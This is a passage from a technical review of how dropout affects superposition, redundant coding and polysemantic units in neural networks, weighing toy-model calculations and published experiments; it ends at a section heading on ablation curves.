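Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes feature i itself. If all the weights shrink equally, the numerator and denominator shrink together and Dᵢ stays the same. Each member of an antipodal pair still gets ½. If one member's squared length is 0.6 and the other's is 0.2, however, the values become 0.75 and 0.25, so unequal shrinkage still affects the result.

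In the orientation experiment, D* usually rose with dropout but sometimes fell at low rates. Shrinkage alone cannot lower D*, so the falls are better evidence than the rises of a change in how the network packs features. Pona's drawings of the two-unit networks are also stronger evidence than his plots of D*, because they show whether four or five features have clearly nonzero directions, which doesn't depend on the exact length of the weights.

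### How strong the evidence is

Both experiments used very small networks and were reported in informal forum posts without peer review. This is a bigger problem for the claim that dropout reduces superposition, which describes a general tendency, than for the claim that dropout *can* align features with units. One clear example is enough to support the latter, and two people found examples independently.

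Pona considered whether the networks with dropout had less superposition only because they performed worse. At p = 0.4 their loss was noticeably higher, and further training did not close the gap. He therefore trained a network without dropout only until its loss matched, and it still had much more superposition than the one with dropout. At p = 0.15, both loss and superposition were between their values without dropout and at p = 0.4. Higher loss alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

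A later result weakens this control somewhat. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a rerun of the ReLU-output model without dropout. In one case, with 20 features and 20 units, the network appeared to have superposition at high sparsity after 1,500 training steps, even though it had room for every feature. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Stopping a network early can therefore make it look more superposed than it would after full training, and this may have happened with Pona's comparison network. The problem does not affect his main comparison, in which neither network was stopped early to match the other's loss.

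The same paper finds that superposition takes over at lower sparsity when there are more features per unit. Neither forum experiment varied the number of features per unit systematically, so they do not show whether the effect of dropout depends on that number.

No published replication of either experiment appears to exist as of October 2026. Recent theoretical work on the model leaves out the dropout term. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, derive upper and lower bounds on its reconstruction loss for a family of activation functions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyzes equally important features and identifies a phase in which some features overlap while the network leaves others out entirely. Without dropout, the reconstruction loss is the same for every rotation of the hidden layer, so these results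 cannot predict when features will line up with units.

Related work gives only indirect support. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) finds that dropout reduces correlations between hidden units in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. These networks learn to imitate another network, not to compress a list of features, so the theory does not address packing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses the ReLU-output model with 100 features and 20 units. It finds that superposition affects how well the network resists small, deliberately chosen changes to its input, and that making the network more resistant changes the amount of superposition. Dropout also disturbs the network, but it does so randomly and acts on the hidden units instead of the input.

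The geometry may also change with size. *The Persian Rug* (2024) analyzes versions of the model with very many features. In these trained networks, all the features play statistically similar roles, and the interference from the others adds up to something like random noise, which the ReLU and the bias largely remove. Unlike a pentagon, such a network does not depend on a few exact angles. The explanation that dropout upsets the balance between bias and interference in a pentagon may therefore not apply to large layers. Experiments with two or five units cannot settle whether dropout would still limit features to antipodal pairs in large layers.

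## Whether dropout makes networks store information redundantly

In some small autoencoders, features align with single units, which gives them no protection against dropout. Many accounts of dropout instead predict that a network trained with missing units will learn to keep spare copies of whatever it needs. The evidence is mixed, partly because people use "redundancy" for several different arrangements.

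### Copies, codes and routes

With exact copies, several units carry the same quantity, such as the strength a of a curve feature. In a distributed code, the remaining units determine the value of a missing one, even though no unit duplicates another. For example, if three units hold a, b and a + b, the network can lose any one of them and still recover both a and b from the other two. Exact copies would need four units to give the same protection. With independent routes, the network reaches the same answer from different evidence, like the bird classifier described earlier, which recognizes a bird from either its beak or its feathers.

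Hinton and colleagues originally claimed that dropout prevents co-adaptation. Copies fit this claim well, because a copy is useful whatever the other units do. Independent routes fit it too. In Srivastava and colleagues' comparison to ten conspiracies of five people, each conspiracy is a route that needs all its members, but one absence can ruin only one route. A distributed code fits the claim badly, because it is redundant but still co-adapted. If three units hold a, b and a + b, and the unit holding a is missing, the next layer has to subtract b from a + b, which requires both remaining units.

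A network can also become less co-adapted without becoming more redundant. In the digit classifier described earlier, suppose unit 1 holds s + e, where s is the evidence for a 7 and e is an error. Unit 2 holds e, and the next layer subtracts it from unit 1's value to recover s. If dropout breaks up this arrangement, unit 1 might come to hold s alone, and unit 2 some unrelated quantity. Neither unit then depends on the other, but s is still stored only in unit 1, so the network still loses s if it loses that unit.

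Better accuracy on new data doesn't show whether dropout prevents co-adaptation, because the model-averaging interpretation also predicts better accuracy. But that interpretation gives a reason to expect redundancy. At p = 0.5, a feature held by one unit is missing from half of the smaller networks that dropout trains. How much this matters depends on what the next layer can do without that feature.

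### Partial loss and total loss

As in the autoencoder calculations, spreading a feature over several units makes total loss rarer but partial loss more common. At a dropout rate of p = 0.2, a feature on a single unit is lost with probability 0.2. If the layer spreads the feature equally over four units, dropout removes all four with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 and at least one with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. Whether spreading helps depends on how many of the units the readout needs.

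| What the readout needs | Probability that it works |
|---|---|
| The only unit that holds the feature | 0.80 |
| All four units | 0.41 |
| At least three of the four | 0.82 |
| At least two of the four | 0.97 |
| At least one of the four | 0.998 |

A readout of four units that still works when one is dropped does hardly better than a readout of a single unit, but one that still works when two are dropped does much better. Training can make a readout tolerate more dropped units by lowering its threshold, but this also increases interference, as in the earlier threshold example.

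Pona predicted that features would concentrate on few units, which makes sense if the readout needs every unit. Marshall and Kirchner predict that information will spread across units, which makes sense if the readout still works when some are dropped.

### Error-correcting codes

The idea that unreliable units encourage redundancy is older than dropout. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro (1992) trained networks whose hidden units misfired at random, and this alone led the networks to develop error-correcting schemes. The average and minimum distances between the hidden representations grew with the probability of a misfire. With a larger minimum distance, more units must fail before one representation can be confused with another.

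Marshall and Kirchner apply coding theory to dropout. They distinguish monosemantic codes, polysemantic codes and superposition, which is a polysemantic code with more features than units. They argue that dropout corrupts the information in monosemantic and superposition codes, but that the information in other polysemantic codes can be recovered.

This classification leaves out plain copying. A layer holding (a, a, b, b) is monosemantic and still retains both a and b after losing any one unit. Recovery requires extra units, and polysemantic units such as the one holding a + b only reduce how many are needed.

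The difference in cost can be large in a deep network. Let C be the capacity of a layer without dropout, meaning the most information it can reliably carry, D the fraction of units that dropout removes, and N the number of dropout layers. If each layer simply passes on what it receives, it loses a fraction D of what the previous layer delivered, and the losses compound:

C(1 − D)ᴺ

With error correction, each layer can repair the damage before passing the information on. The capacity is then about

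C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. For D = 0.1 and N = 12, the network retains 0.28C without error correction and 0.9C with it.

The proof treats a dropped unit as an erasure, meaning a loss at a known position. Its code never uses the value zero, so a zero always marks a dropped unit. But ReLU units often output zero, and later layers can't distinguish an inactive unit from a dropped one. C(1 − D) is also a limit on what any code could achieve, and training isn't guaranteed to find a code that reaches it. Many networks don't have to come close to the limit anyway. A classifier with ten equally common classes has to pass only about 3.3 bits per image to its output, so a wide layer could hold simple copies of that information.

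Marshall and Kirchner tested whether a network can learn error correction. They trained a very deep autoencoder, with dropout, to preserve part of its input, and compared it with a random network that had not learned to do this. They estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the trained network, this information did not decay exponentially with depth, which shows that gradient descent can find an error-correcting scheme when the task requires one. Both networks were exposed to dropout, so the test doesn't show how much redundancy dropout adds in ordinary training.

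### What a steep spectrum proves

For more realistic networks, Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in the eigenspectrum of the activations, which lists the variances along the layer's principal components from largest to smallest. They approximated the kth variance as proportional to kᵅ. If α is −1, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and if α is −2, it has a hundredth. A steep spectrum means that the activations vary mostly along a few directions, as we would expect if many units carry overlapping information.

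The model was a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into a random code and reconstructs them. Its encoder was a ResNet-18 image classifier with new layers at the end. The spectrum generally became steeper as the dropout rate increased. At a rate of 20%, α stayed close to −1. In the middle and late layers, strong dropout also bent the spectrum towards a step, with a group of large variances followed by a sharp drop. An ideal linear error-correcting code would produce a clean step, but the measured steps were rounded, so the researchers suspect that the learned code is partly nonlinear.

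They also tried to predict the input from a few random mixtures of a layer's units. These mixtures explained more of the input's variance at higher dropout rates and in deeper layers, as expected if the layer spreads the same information across many units.

Two details weaken the result. The estimates of α use only components 10 to 50, a small part of the spectrum. The paper is also inconsistent about the first network it analyses. The main text describes training on ImageNet without dropout, but the methods section lists CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a dropout rate of 0.2.

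Using the spectrum to measure redundancy has a more basic problem. In the examples below, a has variance 1, and x, y and z are independent signals, each equally likely to be 1 or −1.

| Activations of the units | Variances of the components | Survives the loss of any one unit? |
|---|---|---|
| (a, 0) | 1, 0 | No |
| (a, a)/√2 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| (x, y, z) | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| (x, y, xy) | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

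The layers (a, 0) and (a, a)/√2 differ only by a rotation, so they have the same spectrum. Protection against missing units depends on where the axes are, so it can't be determined from the spectrum alone. In (x, y, xy), any two units determine the third, but no two units are correlated, so the spectrum is as flat as if all three were independent.

A spectrum can also become steep because the network has discarded information, as the linear networks discussed earlier did when dropout eliminated their weak features. The steeper spectra are therefore consistent with redundancy but don't prove it, although the step and the random mixtures make it more plausible. A more direct test would be to remove units from the trained autoencoder and check how well the rest still determine the input.

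### Neurons that condense onto shared directions

If dropout produces exact copies, they should be visible in the weights. A unit's incoming weights and bias form a vector. If two ReLU units have vectors that point in the same direction, their activations are proportional for every input, so one unit is a copy of the other up to scale. In *Implicit regularization of dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) study how these vectors cluster in direction, which they call condensation.

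In one experiment, networks with 1,000 hidden units learned a simple curve, the sum of two shifted copies of tanh, the S-shaped function that the units also used as their activation. The starting weights were in a range where ordinary training hardly changes their directions. Without dropout, the weights ended near their starting values. With a dropout rate of only 0.1, the weights that did not shrink to zero gathered in a few directions. Both networks fitted the training points, but the output of the one without dropout oscillated much more between them.

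Zhang and Xu found no significant condensation when they trained without dropout on random batches of two examples, which makes each update very noisy. They also took a network that had already fitted the data without dropout and continued training one version with dropout and another without random masks. For the second version, they added to the loss the penalty on squared unit contributions that dropout adds on average. Both versions condensed, so the penalty is enough to cause condensation without noise in the weight updates.

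The penalty also worked about as well as dropout in a classification experiment using the first 1,000 images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Test accuracy was above 88% with either method and 79% with neither.

A small example shows why the penalty favours shared directions. Suppose two ReLU units must together produce outputs of 3 and 1 on two training points, and both units are active on both points. If one unit contributes (2, 0) and the other (1, 1), the squared contributions add up to 6. If each contributes (1.5, 0.5), they add up to 5. Differences between the contributions cancel in the sum, so they raise the penalty without improving the fit. The penalty is lowest when the contributions are equal, which on these two points requires the incoming weights to share a direction.

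This is good evidence for the original claim, since the penalty works against units that cancel each other's errors. However, the optimal two-unit linear network at p = 0.25 relied on such cancellation. The difference is that the linear network had to transmit two independent features, and one linear unit can transmit only one combination of them. The units therefore could not each supply half of the whole map, and some cancellation remained. Dropout discourages this co-adaptation but can't remove it when there are too few units.

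Zhang and Xu prove part of the effect, but only for one-dimensional inputs. Their theorem covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer and an added linear term that fits its training data perfectly. If two units face the same way and switch on at different places in the same inner gap between data points, some tiny change in the weights lowers the penalty while keeping the fit. They also note that a network trained on a single data point shows no condensation.

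Their experiments go further than the theorem. The units of a network with ten inputs and 100 hidden units, trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 to imitate a single tanh unit, ended up sharing only two directions. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they counted the directions needed to come close to every unit's weight vector and divided by the number of units. This ratio tended to be lower with dropout.

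The equal contributions in linear theory could come from duplicating features or from mixing them. Condensation shows that trained nonlinear networks can duplicate features. But a direction that many units share may be a mixture of features, so condensation does not establish that each unit represents only one feature.

This redundancy is also odd because the network gets its copies by representing fewer distinct things. Zhang and Xu describe a condensed network as equivalent to a narrower one. In another test, 1,000 units had to learn a function produced by two units with only six free parameters in total. With dropout, the network generalized well once it had more than six training examples. The spare units had become copies instead of fitting quirks of the training data.

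Condensation can have causes other than dropout. Earlier studies cited by Zhang and Xu found it in ordinary training from other starting weights, and *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies it under weight decay.

### Matched networks with and without dropout

Proca, Rosas and colleagues measured redundancy more directly in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022). They divided the information that units carry about the next layer into three parts. Redundant information is available from either of two units separately, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Synergy is close to what co-adaptation means, so their method measures both the redundancy and the co-adaptation in the original claim.

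The experiments used tiny networks, with two hidden layers of ten units, trained at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. One task was to copy the first of two input bits and ignore the second. The other was to compute XOR, which is true when the two bits differ and can't be determined from either bit alone. Redundancy in the hidden layers rose significantly with dropout on both tasks. On the copying task, dropout also led the network to discard the irrelevant bit.

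The effect on co-adaptation depended on the task. In the copying networks, dropout reduced the number of synergistic units and the network's reliance on them, and performance stayed steady until more than half of the units were removed. The XOR networks trained with dropout were still fragile when they lost synergistic units. Proca and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires the network to combine both bits somewhere.

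Their main measure compares units in pairs, so it would miss the redundancy in (x, y, xy), where no two units share any information. It is better suited to finding copies than distributed codes. This is still the clearest matched evidence that dropout increases redundancy, but the networks had only twenty hidden units.

Bereska and colleagues provide more recent but less direct evidence. They trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, on three small parity tasks, in which the network must determine whether the number of 1s in a group of bits is odd or even. They then used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the activations. To count the features, they calculated each one's share of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four features with equal shares count as 4, but four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%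 count as about 1.2.

Dropout steadily reduced this count, by up to half, and the reduction was sharpest in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature takes up more units so that it isn't lost when some are dropped, which leaves room for fewer features. The sharper reduction in narrow networks fits this explanation, but the count doesn't measure redundancy. For example, a layer holding (a, a, b, b) and one holding (a, b) could both have a count of two. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may instead have learned less. The researchers call the finding preliminary.

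The compression study *RED* (2021) looked for units similar enough to merge. It retrained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with different dropout rates on the last layer, ten times at each rate. On average, merging removed considerably more parameters from the networks trained with dropout, although the results varied a lot. The researchers had expected dropout to reduce redundancy by making better use of the available weights. The result instead supports the idea that dropout produces near-copies of units, at least in the last layer.

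*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes a method for finding sets of units that carry joint information, and applies it to a hidden layer of an MNIST classifier. As dropout increased, the sets became smaller, and the representation looked much less distributed than without dropout. This conflicts with the idea that dropout spreads information through a code that needs many units at once. The result is still compatible with copying, because a layer could have many small sets that each carry the same information. We should also expect smaller sets if dropout reduces co-adaptation.

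### Redundancy without dropout

Wide networks may be redundant however they are trained. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer of various image classifiers and trained a new linear classifier on that subset for a different task. For a ResNet-50, using a random 20% of the 2,048 units gave accuracy within 5% of the full layer's on CIFAR-10.

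They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8. They expected dropout to increase the redundancy, because it forces the network to spread similar information across the layer, but it made almost no difference. A separate penalty on correlations between units also made almost no difference.

The lack of an effect from dropout is strong evidence that it doesn't cause a large increase in this kind of redundancy. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 could already lose 90% of its units and keep 90% of its accuracy. But on a task with 102 kinds of flower, it could lose only 20% of its units and stay that accurate, which left plenty of room for an increase. The measure can also detect effects of training, since networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images were clearly more redundant.

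The layer's width mattered much more. When Nanda and colleagues retrained the network with a narrower last hidden layer, the redundancy decreased, and with only eight units, the new classifier needed more than 90% of them. They suggest that redundancy may be inevitable in a sufficiently wide layer. Part of the reason is that the tasks need only a few dimensions. A random subset of more than about 20% of the layer's units did about as well as the same number of leading principal components.

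Width may also explain why the studies disagree. The networks of Proca and colleagues had only ten units per layer, which left little room for accidental copies, so dropout could add redundancy that a layer of 2,048 units already has. The sharper loss of features in the narrow networks of Bereska and colleagues fits this explanation, because a narrow layer has to represent fewer features to make room for copies. Varying both width and dropout, with the same measure of redundancy, would test it.

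The method of Nanda and colleagues trains a new classifier on each subset of units, so it tests what information the units store, but not whether the network's own later layers could still work without the missing units. Dropout may change how those layers use copies that would exist anyway. Ablation leaves the later layers unchanged, and ablation curves for image classifiers suggest that dropout provides just enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training. However, dropout isn't always necessary for tolerating missing parts, since language models trained without it can partly compensate for an ablation.

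## Whether dropout gives single units one meaning or many

A layer can be redundant because several units respond to the same single feature, or because each feature is spread across units that each respond to several features. Evidence that dropout makes a layer redundant therefore doesn't settle whether its units have one meaning or many. Researchers have argued for both answers, often after measuring different things.

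### Polysemantic units without superposition

The units in the earlier diagonal arrangement, (a + b, a − b)/√2, are polysemantic without superposition. Many researchers and grantmakers treat polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing, according to the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. A layer that copies one feature to four units, as (a, a, a, a)/2, is highly redundant, but each unit has only one meaning.

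Dropout could therefore lower superposition while raising polysemanticity. Here are four ways to use a layer of four units, where features d and e never occur together.

| Activations of the units | Features stored | Polysemantic units | What survives the loss of unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c, d − e) | 5 | 1 | Everything except a |
| (a, a, a, a)/2 | 1 | 0 | a |
| (a, a, b, b)/√2 | 2 | 0 | a and b |
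| (a + b + c, a − b + c, a + b − c, a − b − c)/2 | 3 | 4 | a, b and c |

The first layer is in superposition, although three of its units each have one meaning. Suppose dropout makes it worthwhile to protect every feature against the loss of any one unit. The layer can protect only two features by copying them, but it can protect three by mixing them, because any three units determine a, b and c. For example, if unit 1 is missing, adding units 2 and 3 gives a.

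Superposition disappears in both cases, but the number of polysemantic units falls from one to zero if the layer uses copies and rises from one to four if it uses the mixed code.

### Strokes and sparse activity in MNIST networks

The earliest evidence for clearer units comes from Srivastava and colleagues. They trained two autoencoders on MNIST, each with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units. One had no dropout and the other a dropout rate of 0.5 in the hidden layer. They displayed the pattern each unit had learned as a small image.

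Srivastava and colleagues compared two networks that reconstruct images of digits, one trained with dropout and one without. Single units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image in the network trained with dropout, but didn't seem to detect anything meaningful in the other. The two networks reconstructed new digits about equally well, so the difference isn't simply that one had learned more. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that dropout broke up co-adaptation. However, they judged the units by eye and didn't measure how many things each one responds to.

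Dropout also made the activations sparser, although nothing else in the training encouraged sparsity. On a batch of test images, the average activation was close to 2.0 without dropout and about 0.7 with it. The activations with dropout peaked sharply at zero and very few units were highly active, whereas the most common activations without it were well above zero.

The lower average isn't decisive, because rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can halve its activation without changing the network's output or the dropout penalty. The peak at zero is better evidence, because dividing every activation by the same number can't move a peak from well above zero to zero.

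The penalty on squared contributions is a reason to expect that peak. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for half the images and 3 for the rest, so its mean square is 5. Lowering its bias by 1 changes the activations to 0 and 2, which reduces the mean square to 2. The output biases can restore the missing constant without adding noise, so the network transmits the same information with 60% less dropout noise.

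This argument applies whatever the unit responds to. It gives a reason for units to be inactive often, but a unit that is inactive for most digits could still respond to both a loop and an unrelated stroke.

A second experiment by Srivastava and colleagues supports treating sparsity and clarity as separate properties. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer networks of on–off units that learn the probability distribution of their inputs. The machines also had 256 hidden units and learned from MNIST. Dropout again made the activations much sparser, but this time the features looked coarser than the sharply defined strokes in the machine without dropout. The dropout machine also seemed to have very few dead units by comparison.

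### Sparse activity from other kinds of noise

Noise added to a network's inputs can also favour sparse activity, but for a different reason. Input noise might, for example, add a normally distributed error with variance σ² to the weighted sum of a ReLU unit that detects one feature. When the feature is absent, a unit with zero bias is still active half the time, and its mean squared output is 0.5σ². With a bias of −σ, it is active only 16% of the time, and its mean squared output is about 0.08σ². The negative bias also weakens the unit's response to the feature, so it helps only if the feature is strong or rare enough.

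Dropout on the hidden layer doesn't give a unit the same reason for a negative bias as input noise does. A unit with zero activation stays at zero whatever the mask, so dropout can't make it fire when its feature is absent. The mask adds noise only when the unit is active. Input noise therefore favours units that don't respond to weak evidence of their feature, while dropout favours units that don't transmit a constant a bias could supply. Evidence that one kind of noise produces sparse or specialised units doesn't automatically apply to the other.

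### Scoring units against visual concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score in *Network Dissection*. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 visual concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept.

For each unit of a convolutional network, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They compared the regions above that level with the regions labelled for each concept. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the area that either covers. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04, which is a low bar, since two regions of 100 pixels each need to share only eight. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.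 A layer's overall score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

"Network Dissection" first tested whether clear meanings belong to the units or can be found in any direction. The test used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, which had been trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. After a random rotation of these units, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

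Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concepts fell in both. They also froze the convolutional layers of a scene network and retrained the layers above them, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. We should expect similar accuracy, because they rotated the activations after the ReLU and the next layer's weights can undo that. The rotation preserves the layer's information, but the original units match concepts much better than mixtures of units do.

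The rotation test doesn't show that dropout is responsible. The ReLU already makes these axes special, and the researchers rotated only standard networks.

### AlexNet with and without dropout

Bau and colleagues also compared AlexNets trained under different conditions. Three runs with new random starting weights reached about 50.0% accuracy, and a run without dropout reached 49.2%. The repeated runs had similar numbers of detectors, so random variation probably can't explain large differences in those numbers. The network without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

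This result is often useful evidence that dropout changes what units detect, but weak evidence that it gives them clearer meanings. Dropout acted in the fully connected layers, after the convolutional layer whose units were scored, and no mask ever removed one of those units as a whole. Any effect on them had to come indirectly, through the gradients passed back from the later layers.

The labels are also less reliable for textures. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether each automatic label described the image patches that activated a unit most strongly. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units but only 39% of those for texture units. The method might therefore have mislabeled some of the extra texture detectors in the network without dropout.

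Another possibility is that dropout led to better features, since it also raised accuracy slightly. In a separate comparison of many networks, those with more object detectors tended to have features that worked better on other tasks. But accuracy alone can't explain how many detectors a network has. Batch normalization, which standardises each unit's inputs during training, gave the highest accuracy of the variants, 50.5%, but significantly fewer detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalization lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training.

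A more basic limitation is that Network Dissection keeps only the best match when a unit matches several concepts. A unit that responds to both cats and cars would count as one detector, just like a unit that responds only to cats. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in another network, GoogLeNet, that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. Network Dissection can therefore show that a unit has at least one recognisable meaning, but not that it has only one.

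Another experiment suggests that width matters more than dropout for producing units with clear meanings. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, which had contained its dropout, and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 units. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard network's, but the layer had detectors for many more concepts. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add a significant number of detectors. The comparison is imperfect because the architecture also changed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that clear units need dropout, and it fits the idea that units share concepts when a layer has too few units to represent them separately.

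### Mixed units by accident

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists redundancy among the possible causes of polysemanticity, where single units respond to several features, on the grounds that noise such as dropout leads networks to store information redundantly. The main support for this is Marshall and Kirchner's coding argument. But a network can also store information redundantly by copying a feature across several units that each have one meaning. The argument therefore predicts polysemantic units only if the copies take up too much space or training fails to find that solution. Marshall and Kirchner's experiments measured the spectrum of whole layers, not how many features each unit responds to.

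Units can also become polysemantic by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that regularization and neural noise can cause this even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The forum post *Incidental polysemanticity* explains the regularization case using an autoencoder like the ReLU-output model, with n features, at least as many hidden units, and only one feature present at a time. Training adds an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations.

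The random starting weights spread each feature over all the units. The reconstruction loss then makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink, until a single unit represents the feature. That unit is usually the one with the largest starting weight.

With m units, two features have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same unit. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and one has to move. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, so the features share the unit permanently. Each pair therefore ends up sharing a unit with probability of about 1/(2m). Since n features form roughly n²/2 pairs, we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic units.

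For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers in this range matched the formula. Even with sixteen times as many units as features, a few units had two meanings only because of the starting weights. The example depends on the two features never occurring together, since a unit with opposite weights can't transmit both at once. If they often occurred together, the loss would push them onto separate units.

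L1 penalties can also help give units a single meaning. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), a penalty that was too weak left more units polysemantic, and one that was too strong hurt performance. Starting the biases at negative values, without a penalty, produced about as many single-meaning units as the best L1 penalty, which suggests that initialization can matter as much as the loss function.

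### Whether dropout can cause the same accident

Accidental sharing of this kind requires something that pulls each feature onto a single unit. "Neural noise" covers more than dropout, so it isn't obvious that dropout has this effect. We can check by calculating the expected error for four features in four units, with only one feature present at a time, no biases and weight vectors of length one.

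If each feature has its own unit, dropout adds an error of λ, all of it in the feature's own output. If each feature is instead spread equally over all four units, in perpendicular directions, the error in its own output falls to λ/4. Each of the other three outputs receives noise with variance λ/4, and the ReLU removes the negative half, leaving an error of λ/8 in each. The total is 0.625λ, so spreading gives the lower error.

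In this setting, dropout opposes the L1 penalty. It can still produce polysemantic units in a layer with enough units for every feature, because each unit in the spread arrangement responds to all four features. This sharing would come from dropout rather than the starting weights, so a new random start wouldn't remove it. However, the calculation holds the weights fixed, and one of the forum experiments found features on the axes at dropout rates above 50%. At such rates, dropout might play the role of the L1 penalty and allow accidental sharing. Nobody appears to have counted shared units in that experiment.

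### Fewer effective features in parity networks

Bereska and colleagues found fewer effective features under dropout, but they point out that this doesn't have to contradict the case for mixed units, because they measured superposition and not polysemanticity. They count the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, and rotating a layer rotates those directions without changing their number. The layers (a, b) and (a + b, a − b)/√2 should therefore get the same count, although each unit has a single meaning in the first layer and a mixed one in the second.

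Each input in their parity tasks had 15 numbers. Twelve were data bits, in three groups of four, and the other three indicated which group to use. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU units, and dropout acted just before the ReLU. This has the same effect as dropout just after it, because the ReLU maps zero to zero and preserves positive scaling. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and three sparse autoencoders on each network.

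Bereska and colleagues' explanation is that redundant features leave room for fewer others, although they note that one might have expected redundancy to raise the feature count. They connect this explanation to *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), in which features compete for a layer's limited capacity and each receives a share between 0 and 1. The least useful features would then be lost first.

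However, copying doesn't use up dimensions by itself. The layer (a, a, b, b)/√2 has four dimensions and uses two, which leaves directions such as (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 empty. A third feature c could go there, and the first two units would hold (a + c)/√2 and (a − c)/√2. But if either unit were missing, the network could no longer tell a from c. Redundancy reduces the number of features only if training leaves such directions empty to protect against dropped units. Bereska and colleagues didn't test whether it does, so redundant coding remains a proposed explanation for their result.

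The simplest alternative explanation is that the networks with more dropout learned less, since their accuracy also fell. A network that never learns one of the three parity tasks doesn't need features for it. This could also explain why narrow networks lost the most. At the highest dropout rate, 0.9, a layer of 16 units has only 1.6 units left on average, and in 19% of training examples it has none. A layer of 128 units has about 13 left and almost never loses them all. We should expect the narrow network to perform poorly at such rates whether or not it stores anything redundantly.

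The measure is less certain under redundancy. Bereska and colleagues list redundant encoding among the conditions that violate its assumptions, because the entropy formula treats each feature as separate information. They checked the method on autoencoders with known features, where its results correlated with reference values from the weights (r = 0.94), but they didn't report a similar check with dropout. They recommend using the counts only to compare networks.

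### An experiment to separate the accounts

A test should use inputs with known features, so that researchers don't have to decide afterwards what counts as one meaning. This is hard in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts only because the inputs share a word. A neuron that is active for both a river bank and a savings bank might just detect the word "bank". Labeling each neuron isn't enough either, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, labels don't establish the number of features in a layer or the geometry of their directions.

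If the features are known, one could train networks at several dropout rates and measure three quantities separately. The first is how many features each unit responds to, compared with the same layer after a random rotation. The second is how many units a feature can lose before a decoder fails to recover it. The third is how many features the decoder can recover when all units are present. The accounts predict different combinations of these three results.

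| Main effect of dropout | Features per unit | Units a feature can lose | Recoverable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| It produces copies | Few | More | Fewer in narrow layers |
| It produces a mixed code | More | More | Fewer, but more than with copies |
| It keeps the network from learning | No clear prediction | No increase expected | Fewer, along with lower accuracy |

The task should be easy enough for every network to reach the same accuracy after full training. A useful control would apply the masks along a fixed set of randomly rotated axes. That network would still train with missing directions, but the masks would no longer line up with individual units. If its units became as clear or as mixed as those under ordinary dropout, masking single units would not be the cause of that clarity or mixing.

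Experiments should also vary the layer's width. A layer with barely enough units for its features has no room for copies, and one with far too many may be redundant even without dropout. Copies should be easiest to tell apart from a mixed code at intermediate widths, where the layer has more units than features but fewer than two units per feature.

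## Reliance on single units and its link to generalization

A unit can have one clear meaning and still be dispensable, because other units carry the same information or because later layers make little use of it. To find out how much a trained network depends on its units, researchers remove some of them and measure how far its accuracy falls. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, applied this test to image classifiers and found that networks that depend heavily on single units tend to do worse on new data. In their experiments, dropout, which removes units throughout training, reduced this dependence only up to a point.

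### Ablation curves and added noise

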